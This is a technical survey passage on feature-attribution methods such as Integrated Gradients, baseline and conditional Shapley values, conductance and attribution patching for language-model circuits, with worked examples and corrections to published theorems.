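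The theorem extends from monomials to other functions through the Taylor polynomials of F around the baseline. The polynomial of order l contains all terms up to degree l, with coefficients determined by the derivatives of F at the baseline. The continuity condition requires the attributions of these polynomials to approach those of F as l grows. According to the theorem, IG is the only method for analytic functions that satisfies this condition and divides each monomial's value among its variables in proportion to their exponents.

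The theorem as stated needs two corrections. First, it leaves out linearity, although the paper's summary table includes it. Without linearity, a method that uses IG for multiples of monomials and the Shapley value for every other function would also satisfy both conditions, because the Shapley value depends only on the function's values at finitely many corners, and these values converge whenever the Taylor polynomials do.

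The other problem is that Taylor polynomials need not converge on the whole range of inputs. For the sigmoid function with baseline 0, they converge only up to an input of π. At the input 4, the output rises by about 0.48, but the Taylor polynomials of orders 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 rise by 1, −0.33, 1.8, −1.65 and 3.94. IG therefore fails the continuity condition for a function that is common in neural networks. The theorem is correct for any function whose Taylor polynomials and their slopes converge everywhere in the box, as they do for polynomials and exponentials. To cover all smooth functions, the condition can instead require continuity for any sequence of polynomials whose values and slopes approach those of F throughout the box. IG satisfies this version, and such polynomials exist for every smooth function.

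### From smooth functions to ReLU networks

The monomial argument does not apply directly to ReLU networks, which have no Taylor series at their kinks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend it to these networks using the softplus approximation described earlier. The IG attributions of the smoothed network converge to those of the original if the part of the straight line inside the exceptional set has length zero. Softplus differs from ReLU by at most (ln 2)/α, so the smoothed network's output converges uniformly to the original's as α grows. The slope of softplus is Sigmoid(αz), which approaches 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. Outside the exceptional set, the gradients therefore converge too, and so do their integrals along the line.

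Convergence can be slow near a kink. For max(x₁, x₂), computed as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.99), IG gives (1, 0). The attributions of the smoothed function are:

| α | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.620 | 0.376 |
| 1,000 | 0.931 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

This result concerns only IG, so it does not extend uniqueness to ReLU networks. Another method could agree with IG on every smooth function and still give different attributions for ReLU networks. Ruling out such a method requires also assuming that attributions follow the limit, or imposing a condition such as NDP.

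### How the theorems exclude the Shapley value

The table compares the single-path theorem and the other three theorems, including the corrections to the last one. "Networks" means networks with ReLU and max layers wherever IG is defined.

| Theorem | Functions | Axioms | Condition that excludes the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | analytic functions and networks | symmetry, ASI | the method uses one monotone path |
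| Proportionality | analytic functions and networks | completeness, linearity, ASI, NDP, proportionality | proportionality |
| Symmetric monotonicity | analytic functions; networks with NDP or difference quotients | completeness, dummy, linearity, symmetric monotonicity | comparison between different features |
| Monomials | analytic functions | linearity, division by exponents, continuity | division by exponents |

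Each of the last three conditions, together with the other axioms in its row, forces IG's attributions for every polynomial, and IG satisfies all of them. The three conditions are therefore not independent reasons for choosing IG. Anyone who rejects (12, 6) for x₁²x₂ must, in each row, reject the condition or at least one of the other axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. They think the less common axioms indicate the contexts in which IG is preferable, and expect other contexts to call for properties that favour other methods.

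### Exact computation

For most networks, software approximates the IG integral with a sum. If the output is a polynomial, a small number of gradients gives the exact value. In *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) design a graph neural network whose output is a polynomial. A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule whose nodes are atoms, and each layer combines the features of neighbouring nodes.

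Their network, PolyGIN, modifies GIN, a standard architecture. It replaces each ReLU with z + θz², with a learned θ, and replaces normalisation with a learned scaling factor. Each block of layers can at most double the degree of the polynomial, so a network with L blocks has degree at most 2ᴸ. Along the straight line, its partial derivatives are polynomials in t of degree at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a weighted sum over m specially chosen points, is exact for polynomials up to degree 2m − 1, so 2ᴸ⁻¹ points are enough to compute their integrals exactly.

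For x₁²x₂ at (3, 2), two points are enough, at t ≈ 0.211 and t ≈ 0.789. The derivative with respect to x₁ is about 0.54 at the first point and 7.46 at the second. Their average is 4, and multiplying it by the change of 3 in x₁ gives exactly 12.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments with four blocks and eight points, the attributions added up to the change in output except for rounding errors. On five benchmarks, PolyGIN's accuracy was at most 0.9 percentage points below that of the standard network, and on one it was higher, but on three of the five PolyGIN trained for two to eight times as many passes through the data. The nodes the framework selected also affected predictions more than those selected by IG with 50 points or by four other methods. This comparison tests the architecture and the attribution procedure together, so it does not isolate the benefit of exact integration.

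The guarantee applies to the score before the final softmax, not to the resulting probability, and it does not cover ReLU, batch normalisation or standard attention layers. The number of points required also doubles with every block, and ten blocks would need 512, more than the 20 to 300 that usually suffice for an approximation.

If every term of the polynomial has the same degree M and the baseline is zero, IG equals gradient times input divided by M, so computing it takes only one gradient. For x₁²x₂ at (3, 2), gradient times input is (36, 18), and dividing by 3 gives (12, 6).

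The same shortcut works for ReLU networks without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. As Feng and colleagues note, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth proved in 2021 that such networks allow an axiomatic attribution with one forward and one backward pass. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number t multiplies its output by t, so the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input. IG therefore equals gradient times input. For max(x₁, x₂) at (3, 2), both give (3, 0).

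A bias breaks this pattern. The network f from the comparison with DeepLIFT contains the constant −1, and at (3, 1) gradient times input gives (3, −1), while IG gives (1.5, −0.5). A nonzero baseline can have a similar effect even without biases. If the baseline for max(x₁, x₂) is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), x₂ is larger on the first half of the line to (3, 2) and x₁ is larger on the second half. IG then gives (1.5, 0.5), which adds up to the output's increase of 2, while multiplying the gradient at the input by the change in each feature still gives (3, 0).

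## Baselines and missing features: which game is being divided

Shapley's theorem starts from a game, in which every coalition already has a worth. A trained model does not define a game by itself, because it has no output unless every feature has a value. Before applying the Shapley value, someone has to decide what the model returns when only the features in a coalition S are present, and different decisions produce different games. The theorem determines the shares within each game, but not which game to use. Choosing a baseline for IG raises the same problem.

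### The SHAP theorem

The best-known uniqueness theorem for Shapley values in machine learning is the one for SHAP in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The theorem takes the step from model to game as given. For an input x, a fixed map turns each coalition S of the M features into an actual input for the model, and fₓ(S) is the model's output there. The theorem states that only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions:

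- Local accuracy: the attributions and fₓ(∅) add up to f(x).
- Missingness: a feature that is already absent from x gets zero.
- Consistency: if feature i adds at least as much to every coalition in model f′ as in model f, its attribution in f′ is at least as large.

Local accuracy is completeness, and consistency is Young's strong monotonicity. Missingness concerns features that the input lacks, for example because a measurement failed. It is different from the dummy axiom, which concerns features that the model ignores.

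Van Batenburg's counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated because it omits symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi had already made this point in 2020. Van Batenburg also found two errors that appear when x lacks some features. One is in the symmetry condition, which compares features across all coalitions, including those that contain features absent from x. Suppose x contains only feature 1, and the model returns 0 with no features, 1 with either feature alone and 2 with both. Symmetry requires the two features to get equal attributions, and missingness requires feature 2 to get zero, so feature 1 must also get zero. But local accuracy requires the attributions to sum to 1, so no method can satisfy all three conditions.

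The other error is in the printed formula. Suppose features 1 and 2 out of three are present, and the model returns 0 with no features, 2 with exactly these two and 1 with any other coalition. The formula gives each of the two features 1/2, but their attributions should sum to 2. Its weights count all M features instead of only those present in x. They are also the weights for the coalition before feature i joins, but the formula applies them to the coalition that includes i.

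Van Batenburg's version corrects the weights, adds symmetry, and restricts both symmetry and consistency to coalitions of features that x contains. Only the Shapley value satisfies these conditions together with local accuracy and missingness. The proof turns each model into a game and applies Young's theorem. It must also turn every game back into a model, so it assumes that different coalitions correspond to different inputs. A black pixel with a black replacement value breaks this assumption, because the picture is the same whether the pixel is present or absent. The proof also gives each coalition a single input, so it does not directly cover games that average the output over many inputs.

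Neither version of the theorem specifies how to fill in the absent features. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) makes this explicit by claiming uniqueness only among methods that use "conditional dependence to measure missingness".

### Three games from one model

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and suppose that x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, with both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. To explain the output at (1, 1), one can fill in the absent features in at least three ways:

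- Baseline: an absent feature takes a fixed value, here 0. The result is baseline Shapley.
- Independent replacement: absent features take random values from the data, regardless of the values of the present features, and the worth is the average output. Researchers call the result the interventional or marginal Shapley value.
- Conditional expectation: the worth is the average output over the cases that agree with x on the present features. The result is the conditional Shapley value.

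The table gives the model's output for each coalition and the resulting Shapley values.

| Game | No features | x₁ only | x₂ only | Both | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Independent replacement | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional expectation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |

All three rows satisfy Shapley's axioms. The model ignores x₂, but in the conditional game x₂ is not a null player, because learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1.

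Independent replacement can refer to two different games. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes a version that draws the absent features jointly, which preserves the correlations among them. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes one that draws each feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two using the function x₁x₂ and the same data. At (1, 1), the attributions add up to 0.5 with joint draws and 0.75 with separate draws.

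Causal SHAP, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses another game. It sets the features in S to their values by intervention and lets the effects spread to other features. In the example, if x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and the attributions are (0.25, 0.25). If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ leaves x₁ unchanged, and the attributions are (0.5, 0). *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* notes that this method also satisfies all four Shapley axioms.

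Researchers disagree about which game is the usual one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional version the most common. Both attribute their version to Lundberg and Lee. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the marginal version dominates recent papers and the most widely used software. Readers of SHAP values therefore need to check which game produced them.

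### Problems with conditional expectations

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that Shapley's uniqueness result does not apply to the choice between these versions, because the versions give different outputs. They mainly criticize the conditional game. They accept that its Shapley value satisfies the axioms when the axioms are stated for the game, but they want the axioms to hold for the model.

The conditional game can violate dummy in this sense even when the features are only loosely related. Suppose the model returns x₂², and nearly all the data are split equally between (1, 1) and (1, 2), with a very rare third case, (5, 5). The output at (5, 5) is 25, and the average output is about 2.5. A value of 5 in either feature identifies the case, so whichever feature joins first gets the whole difference of about 22.5. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets about 11.25, although the model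 ignores x₁.

The same thing happens whenever none of an input's feature values occurs elsewhere in the data, which is common with continuous measurements. The first feature to join then identifies the input, so all features get equal attributions whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients with a linear model that used only three of ten features. The conditional game gave nonzero attributions to the seven unused features, while baseline Shapley gave them zero. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. One remedy is to average over patients with similar rather than identical values, but the attributions then depend on the cut-off for similarity. Cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations gave different results.

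Demand monotonicity can fail as well. Let f = 100x₁ + x₂, with (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally likely. The attribution of x₂ falls from about 16.1 at (1, 0) to about −7.9 at (1, 1), although f increases with x₂. This happens because x₂ = 0 guarantees that x₁ = 1, which adds 100 to f.

Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that the conditional game violates linearity, but their example changes the set of players. They add x₁ to the model x₂² and compare the attributions at (5, 5). When they explain x₂² alone, they leave out x₁, so x₂ gets the full 22.5. For the sum, they include both features, and x₂ gets 13.25. If both features are players throughout, x₂ gets 11.25 from x₂² and 2 from x₁, which add up to 13.25, as linearity requires. The example does show that adding a feature the model doesn't use to the set of players can halve another feature's attribution.

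### Uniqueness of baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi's alternative is a theorem about the model itself. They prove that, among methods that take a baseline as given, baseline Shapley is the only complete method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance (ASI), symmetry and demand monotonicity. They carry this result over from Friedman and Moulin's characterisation of the Shapley-Shubik method. Demand monotonicity is the axiom that excludes IG.

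The proof uses the same reduction to cost sharing as the claim about IG, so it also needs attributions to be nonnegative when the function never decreases. For polynomials, the listed axioms imply this. Suppose feature i stays at its baseline value of 0, and consider a term xᵢ²g, where g does not depend on xᵢ. Doubling the numbers on feature i's scale turns the term into xᵢ²g/4. Linearity then divides feature i's attribution by 4, but ASI requires it to stay the same, so it must be zero. The same argument works for other powers of xᵢ, and the dummy axiom gives zero for terms without xᵢ. If xᵢ then rises, demand monotonicity prevents its attribution from falling below zero. For other smooth functions, adding non-decreasing positivity (NDP) as an axiom guarantees nonnegative attributions, as it does for IG.

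The theorem does not specify a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this freedom as useful because the baseline can express what the explanation is for. A rejected loan applicant may want to know only about things they can change, such as a missing diploma. If the baseline uses the applicant's own age, age gets zero attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi also show that the conditional game can come arbitrarily close to any baseline game with a suitable distribution, so choosing a baseline is a special case of choosing a distribution. For example, each feature could independently take its baseline value almost always and its input value very rarely.

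### The case for realistic data

The argument for conditional expectations is that the other games evaluate the model on inputs that never occur. In the example with x₂ = x₁, the baseline game uses f(1, 0) and f(0, 1), but the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Training does not determine what a model returns on inputs outside the data. The model 6x₁ − 5x₂ makes the same predictions as x₁ on all the data, yet its attributions are (6, −5) with a zero baseline and (3, −2.5) with independent replacement. The conditional game gives (0.25, 0.25) for both models.

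The worth of S in the conditional game can also be interpreted as the best guess, in terms of squared error, of the model's output given only the features in S. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* cites work by Covert and colleagues on such information-theoretic properties as a reason to prefer the conditional game.

The reply is that a model is a program whose inputs one can set at will. Independent replacement corresponds to an intervention that sets the features in S and leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* reports that SHAP's developers later adopted the marginal game because of this causal interpretation. Under such an intervention, x₂ has no effect on f = x₁ and gets no credit, even if its values predict the output perfectly.

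No complete method can both satisfy dummy and depend only on what a model does on real data. The models x₁ and x₂ agree on all the data in the example, so such a method would have to give them the same attributions. Dummy gives x₂ zero in the first model and x₁ zero in the second, so both features would get zero in both models. But completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference being divided, which is nonzero.

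The choice therefore depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses an applicant's ethnicity needs a method that gives unused features zero. Another auditor may want to know whether the output reveals ethnicity through other features, such as the postcode. The conditional game accounts for such connections, but it cannot show whether the model uses ethnicity directly. It is also harder to compute, because the conditional distributions are usually unknown and must be estimated for many coalitions.

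### The baseline of Integrated Gradients

IG gives zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit even if the network recognises the object by its dark parts.

Suppose a detector for a black pixel next to a white one has output F(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)x₂, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The input (0, 1) is a perfect match and gives an output of 1.

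| Baseline | Output at baseline | Pixel 1 (black) | Pixel 2 (white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

F is multilinear, so baseline Shapley gives the same attributions as IG in every row. The baseline matters more here than the choice between the two methods.

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero. Liu and colleagues object that a model may have several such baselines, and give the example x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. But this function has only one variable, so by completeness all three baselines give the same attribution. The detector is a better example, because the black and white baselines both have an output of zero and lead to opposite attributions.

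*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) applies a similar criterion to text. It compares four baselines for a language model that detects psychological markers such as agency, and the criterion favors baselines that give a low model output. Mask tokens, which stand for hidden words, did best, a zero baseline was slightly worse, and padding tokens and the mean did worst. On another measure, all four did almost equally well. A low baseline output makes the attributions add up to nearly the whole output, but as the detector shows, it does not determine how to divide that output.

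### Recent work on choosing a baseline

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose a more specific rule for binary classifiers. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where both classes have probability 0.5, because the model is neutral there. It should also be within the range of the data and be the boundary point closest to the input, so that the straight line from the baseline to the input does not cross the boundary again. Their algorithm finds boundary points by moving repeatedly towards random examples of whichever class currently has the lower probability, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches 0.5.

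Morasso and colleagues tested the rule on four synthetic datasets, the largest with 2,500 simulated brain images and 5,290 features, 53 of them informative. The algorithm's boundary points generally agreed with those from two existing methods. In the examples shown, baselines chosen by the rule gave only positive attributions, while other baselines gave mixed signs. They see the positive signs as an advantage, but the rule largely guarantees them. The shortest path from the boundary to the input starts along the gradient, so every feature initially moves in the direction that raises the score.

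A linear model shows the drawback of using the closest boundary point as the baseline. Suppose the log-odds are x₁ + x₂ and the input is (3, 1). The closest boundary point is (1, −1), and IG divides the log-odds of 4 into (2, 2). It would also give equal shares at (1, 3) or (4, 0), because the shares depend only on the model's coefficients. The attributions therefore don't show which feature is unusually high in a given input.

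*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures how much the baseline matters for images by comparing three baselines on 500 ImageNet pictures with the classifier ResNet18. The score, DiffID, is the difference between the results of an insertion test, which adds the most important pixels to an empty picture, and a deletion test, which removes them from the original. A higher score is better.

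| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

IG's score nearly doubles when a blurred picture replaces the zero baseline. Spectral IG, the method the paper proposes, scores highest with the zero and blurred baselines, but Guided IG is slightly ahead with a mean-colour baseline.

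Deletion and insertion scores cannot settle the choice of baseline, because they also need a baseline to replace the pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues studied 11 replacement baselines with more than 20,000 explanations in *Back to the Baseline* (2025). In one experiment, they ranked over 15 attribution methods by deletion score on more than 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking changed greatly with the baseline.

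Even for a linear model, the best method provably depends on how pixels are deleted. If deletion sets pixels to zero, gradient times input, IG and two other methods are optimal. If deletion adds uniform noise, the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it are optimal. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, while the average effect of the noise depends only on the weight.

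Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove information without producing images unlike the training data. None of the existing baselines they tested met both conditions. The network still confidently predicted a class for most images that contained only the baseline, so an image that looks empty to a person may not be neutral for a network. Insertion rankings were more stable than deletion rankings, but about 80% of the insertion score came from unrealistic images.

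Filling the gap with realistic content creates a different problem. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an image generator will replace the missing snow with more snow, so the image still contains the information the network used. The conditional game has the same problem, since x₂ can stand in for a missing x₁. Picard and colleagues instead compute an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This gave a better trade-off in their tests, but the baseline differs for every network.

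### Axioms for the choice of baseline

The axioms behind the uniqueness theorems for IG and baseline Shapley take the baseline as given. They do not select one, because no axiom relates a model's attributions at the same input under different baselines. The Dummy axiom excludes the conditional game when features depend on each other, but it allows every fixed baseline and independent replacement.

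The axioms become more restrictive if they apply to the whole procedure, including the rule that chooses the baseline. ASI then excludes always using zero as the baseline, because 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures. It also excludes using the closest boundary point. In the linear example, if we change the first feature's units so that its values double, the input becomes (6, 1) and the log-odds become x₁/2 + x₂. The closest boundary point is now (4.4, −2.2), and the attributions change from (2, 2) to (0.8, 3.2). IG satisfies ASI for any fixed baseline, but the closest-point rule picks a different baseline after the change of units.

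Attributions can violate linearity when the baseline depends on the model, as it does with Morasso and colleagues' boundary points and Picard and colleagues' computed picture. If two models have different baselines and their sum has a third, the attributions for the sum need not equal the sum of the two models' attributions.

The mean of the data passes both tests, since it changes with the units and does not depend on the model. So do the median and a fixed physical reference such as the freezing point of water. Choosing among these requires deciding what the explanation should compare the input with. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

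## Extensions to internal units, several baselines and interactions

The theorems for IG concern attributions to single input features, for one output and one baseline, in a model that has gradients. Much practical work goes beyond these limits. Each extension leaves some axioms unchanged and requires rewording others, and several of the resulting methods have no uniqueness theorem.

### Conductance

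Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended IG to hidden neurons. Split the network at one layer, so that F(x) = G(H(x)), where H gives the activations of the neurons in that layer and G computes the output from them. By the chain rule, part of feature i's gradient passes through neuron j. Integrating that part along IG's straight line γ gives

IGᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂Hⱼ · ∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ dt.

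Adding these numbers over the neurons gives IGᵢ, and adding them over the features gives neuron j's conductance. The conductances in any layer therefore add up to F(x) − F(x′), so conductance also satisfies completeness.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance is a path method. The sum Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which neuron j's activation changes along the line, so

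Conductanceⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂Hⱼ (H(γ(t))) · d/dt Hⱼ(γ(t)) dt.

This is the path method for G along the path that the activations follow while the input moves in a straight line. That path is usually curved, and a neuron's activation can reverse direction along it.

Suppose the input x rises from 0 to 2. Neuron a equals x until x reaches 1 and 2 − x after that, neuron b equals x, and the output is ab, which is 0 at both ends. The conductance of a is ∫₀¹ x dx = 1/2 while a rises and −∫₁² x dx = −3/2 while it falls, for a total of −1. The conductance of b is 1.

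As a function of the activations, ab does not decrease between (0, 0) and (0, 2), so non-decreasing positivity (NDP), if stated for neurons, would rule out the conductance of −1. The theorem on monotone paths therefore does not cover conductance. Symmetry also fails for neurons. If a = x and b = x² both rise from 0 to 1, the conductance is 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b, even though the output ab is symmetric in a and b.

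Conductance is linear in G when H is fixed. It also satisfies two forms of the dummy axiom, giving a neuron zero if the output does not depend on it or if the inputs do not affect it. Implementation invariance needs restating, because two networks that compute the same F can have different neurons. Conductance depends on the functions H and G but not on how the network computes them. Dhamdhere and colleagues offer no uniqueness theorem but defend conductance as the natural way to decompose IG.

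One can also apply IG to G directly, along the straight line between the two sets of activations. The neurons are then the features, and all the axioms and theorems for IG apply to G. In the example with output ab, both neurons get zero attribution because a is zero along the whole line. However, the line may pass through activations that no input produces.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability* recommends this second method and argues that it is the only one that satisfies a condition on changes of basis. A hidden layer has no obviously preferred coordinates, so we can rotate them until the activation vector lies along the first axis. The condition is that, with a zero baseline, the first coordinate should then get the whole attribution. As stated, this excludes no monotone path, because only one coordinate changes after the rotation and every monotone path between the two points is therefore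 the straight line. The argument needs the stronger requirement that the path rotates with the coordinates. It also relies on Friedman's theorem without NDP.

Apollo Research also points out that if every layer uses its mean activation as the baseline, the attributions to one layer need not add up to the activations of the next, because a layer's mean activation often differs from what the layer computes from the previous layer's mean.

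### Tests on language models

Attributions to internal components are easier to test than attributions to inputs, because researchers can intervene on the components directly. Early tests of IG gave mixed results. On an image classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between conductance and the effect of removing single filters. The correlation for gradient times activation was 0.92, although they note that removing filters one at a time favours gradient times activation. On a digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues found that DeepLIFT predicted the effect of resetting a group of neurons better than conductance did. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 146 for DeepLIFT and 256 for conductance.

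Researchers now search language models for circuits, small sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. The standard test is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on a second, slightly different input and measures the change in output. Testing every connection this way is slow because each needs its own run of the network, and even GPT-2 Small, an early model, has on the order of 10,000 connections, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change by the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this estimate is unreliable where the gradient is close to zero, a problem that plain gradients also have when used to attribute an output to inputs.

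A variant called EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with an average over points on the straight line between the two inputs. *Beyond Patching* specifies that this line lies in the space of input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words. The method then multiplies the average gradient by the component's total change in activation. This differs from both conductance and IG on the activations, as the example with output ab shows:

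| Method | Neuron a | Neuron b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| IG on the activations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average gradient times total change | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output does not change, so the last method violates completeness. The uniqueness theorems for IG therefore do not support it. Completeness matters less in a circuit search than in dividing a score, because the search mainly needs a ranking.

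To evaluate a ranking, researchers keep the highest-ranked components, patch the rest, and measure how much of the model's original preference for the right answer over the alternative remains. Averaging the result over circuit sizes gives a faithfulness score. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), EAP-IG scored higher than the single-gradient method in seven of eight comparisons and was more stable. In one comparison, the single-gradient score for a Llama model fell from 0.958 to 0.840 after instruction tuning, while EAP-IG stayed above 0.91 for all the tuned models.

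Other methods now match or exceed IG. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with propagation coefficients from LRP and reports faithfulness comparable to IG's with less computation. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking directly to preserve the model's behaviour at every circuit size. On the public test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, it significantly outperformed every baseline they tested, including a tuned version of IG. It scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, where the runner-up scored 1.95. These scores can exceed 1 because a circuit may give the right answer a larger margin over the alternatives than the full model does. Arora and colleagues also warn that large circuits dominate the score.

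A more direct test is to measure how closely an estimate matches the effect of patching one component. If the component's activation moves along a straight line while the rest of the input stays fixed, the integral equals the patching effect by completeness. The only error is then numerical, but each component needs a separate integral along its own line.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose adding a second-order term to the single-gradient estimate. The term is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H now denotes the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Applying the correction in K smaller steps reduces the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K². In their hardest test, this stepwise method was more accurate than IG with less than a third of the compute. With equal compute, its error was 1.2 percentage points lower. They estimate that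 IG takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with at least 8 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps of their method reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network's response after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based only on the component therefore miss most of the error.

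### Several baselines

In the earlier pixel detector, black and white baselines give opposite attributions, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Erion and colleagues introduced expected gradients, which averages IG over a distribution of baselines. If black and white are equally likely, each pixel gets 1/2. One can estimate this average without computing a separate integral for each baseline, by repeatedly drawing a random baseline and a random point on the line from it to the input, multiplying the gradient at that point by x − x′, and averaging the results.

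Lundstrom and colleagues worked out what happens to the axioms. Implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance (ASI) carry over directly. The others need restating for a random baseline X′:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average of F(X′).
- Sensitivity(a): if only feature i ever differs from its input value, and the average of F(X′) differs from F(x), feature i gets a nonzero attribution.
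- Symmetry: if F treats features i and j alike, their input values are equal, and swapping Xᵢ′ and Xⱼ′ leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged, they get equal attributions.
- NDP: if F is non-decreasing from every possible baseline to x, no attribution is negative.

Expected gradients satisfies all of these, but the new sensitivity(a) allows attributions from different baselines to cancel. Let F(x) = x, with input 1/2 and baselines 0 and 1 equally likely. The attributions for the two baselines are 1/2 and −1/2, so their average is zero, although the feature changes the output in both comparisons. The axiom does not apply because the output at the input and the average output over the baselines are both 1/2.

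Averaging baseline Shapley over the same distribution also satisfies these properties, so expected gradients is not the only method that does, and Lundstrom and colleagues do not claim that it is. The theorems that single out IG for one baseline do not establish that expected gradients is unique either, because a method could use IG for a single baseline and the average of baseline Shapley in all other cases.

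One more axiom would close this gap by requiring the attributions for a mixture of two baseline distributions to be the same mixture of their separate attributions. Any distribution over finitely many baselines is a mixture of single baselines, so a method that equals IG for each single baseline must then equal expected gradients.

### Interactions between features

In the product x₁x₂ with baseline zero, neither feature has any effect alone, but attributing half the output to each does not show this. Interaction indices assign numbers to groups of features as well as to single features, usually up to a chosen group size. The examples here use single features and pairs. Completeness now requires all these numbers to add up to the change in output, and dummy requires any group containing an irrelevant feature to get zero.

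*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) proposed Integrated Hessians, which applies IG twice. It computes feature i's IG attribution as a function of the input, then uses IG to divide that function among the features. For a monomial, IG divides the value in proportion to the exponents, so the second application divides each share in the same proportions. If the exponents are mᵢ and their sum is M, the term for i and j is (mᵢmⱼ/M²) · F(x). A pair receives two such terms, one for (i, j) and one for (j, i).

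Two other indices treat each feature as simply absent or present. Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal introduced one in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2020), and Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar introduced the other in *Faith-Shap* (2023). A fourth method, Sum of Powers, comes from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023). It gives the effect of a larger group only to pairs, in proportion to the sum of the exponents in each pair. For x₁²x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4) with baseline zero, the methods divide the output of 48 as follows:

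| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 12 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Faith-Shap | −8 | −8 | −8 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 12 |

The example also shows why Shapley's four axioms no longer determine a unique answer. If features are only absent or present, the monomial is a unanimity game with value 48. The three features are interchangeable, so by symmetry each feature gets the same number s and each pair the same number p. Completeness then requires 3s + 3p = 48, or s + p = 16. One equation is enough when only single features receive shares, but it cannot determine both s and p. Each index therefore needs another axiom, and each choice of axiom leads to a different uniqueness theorem.

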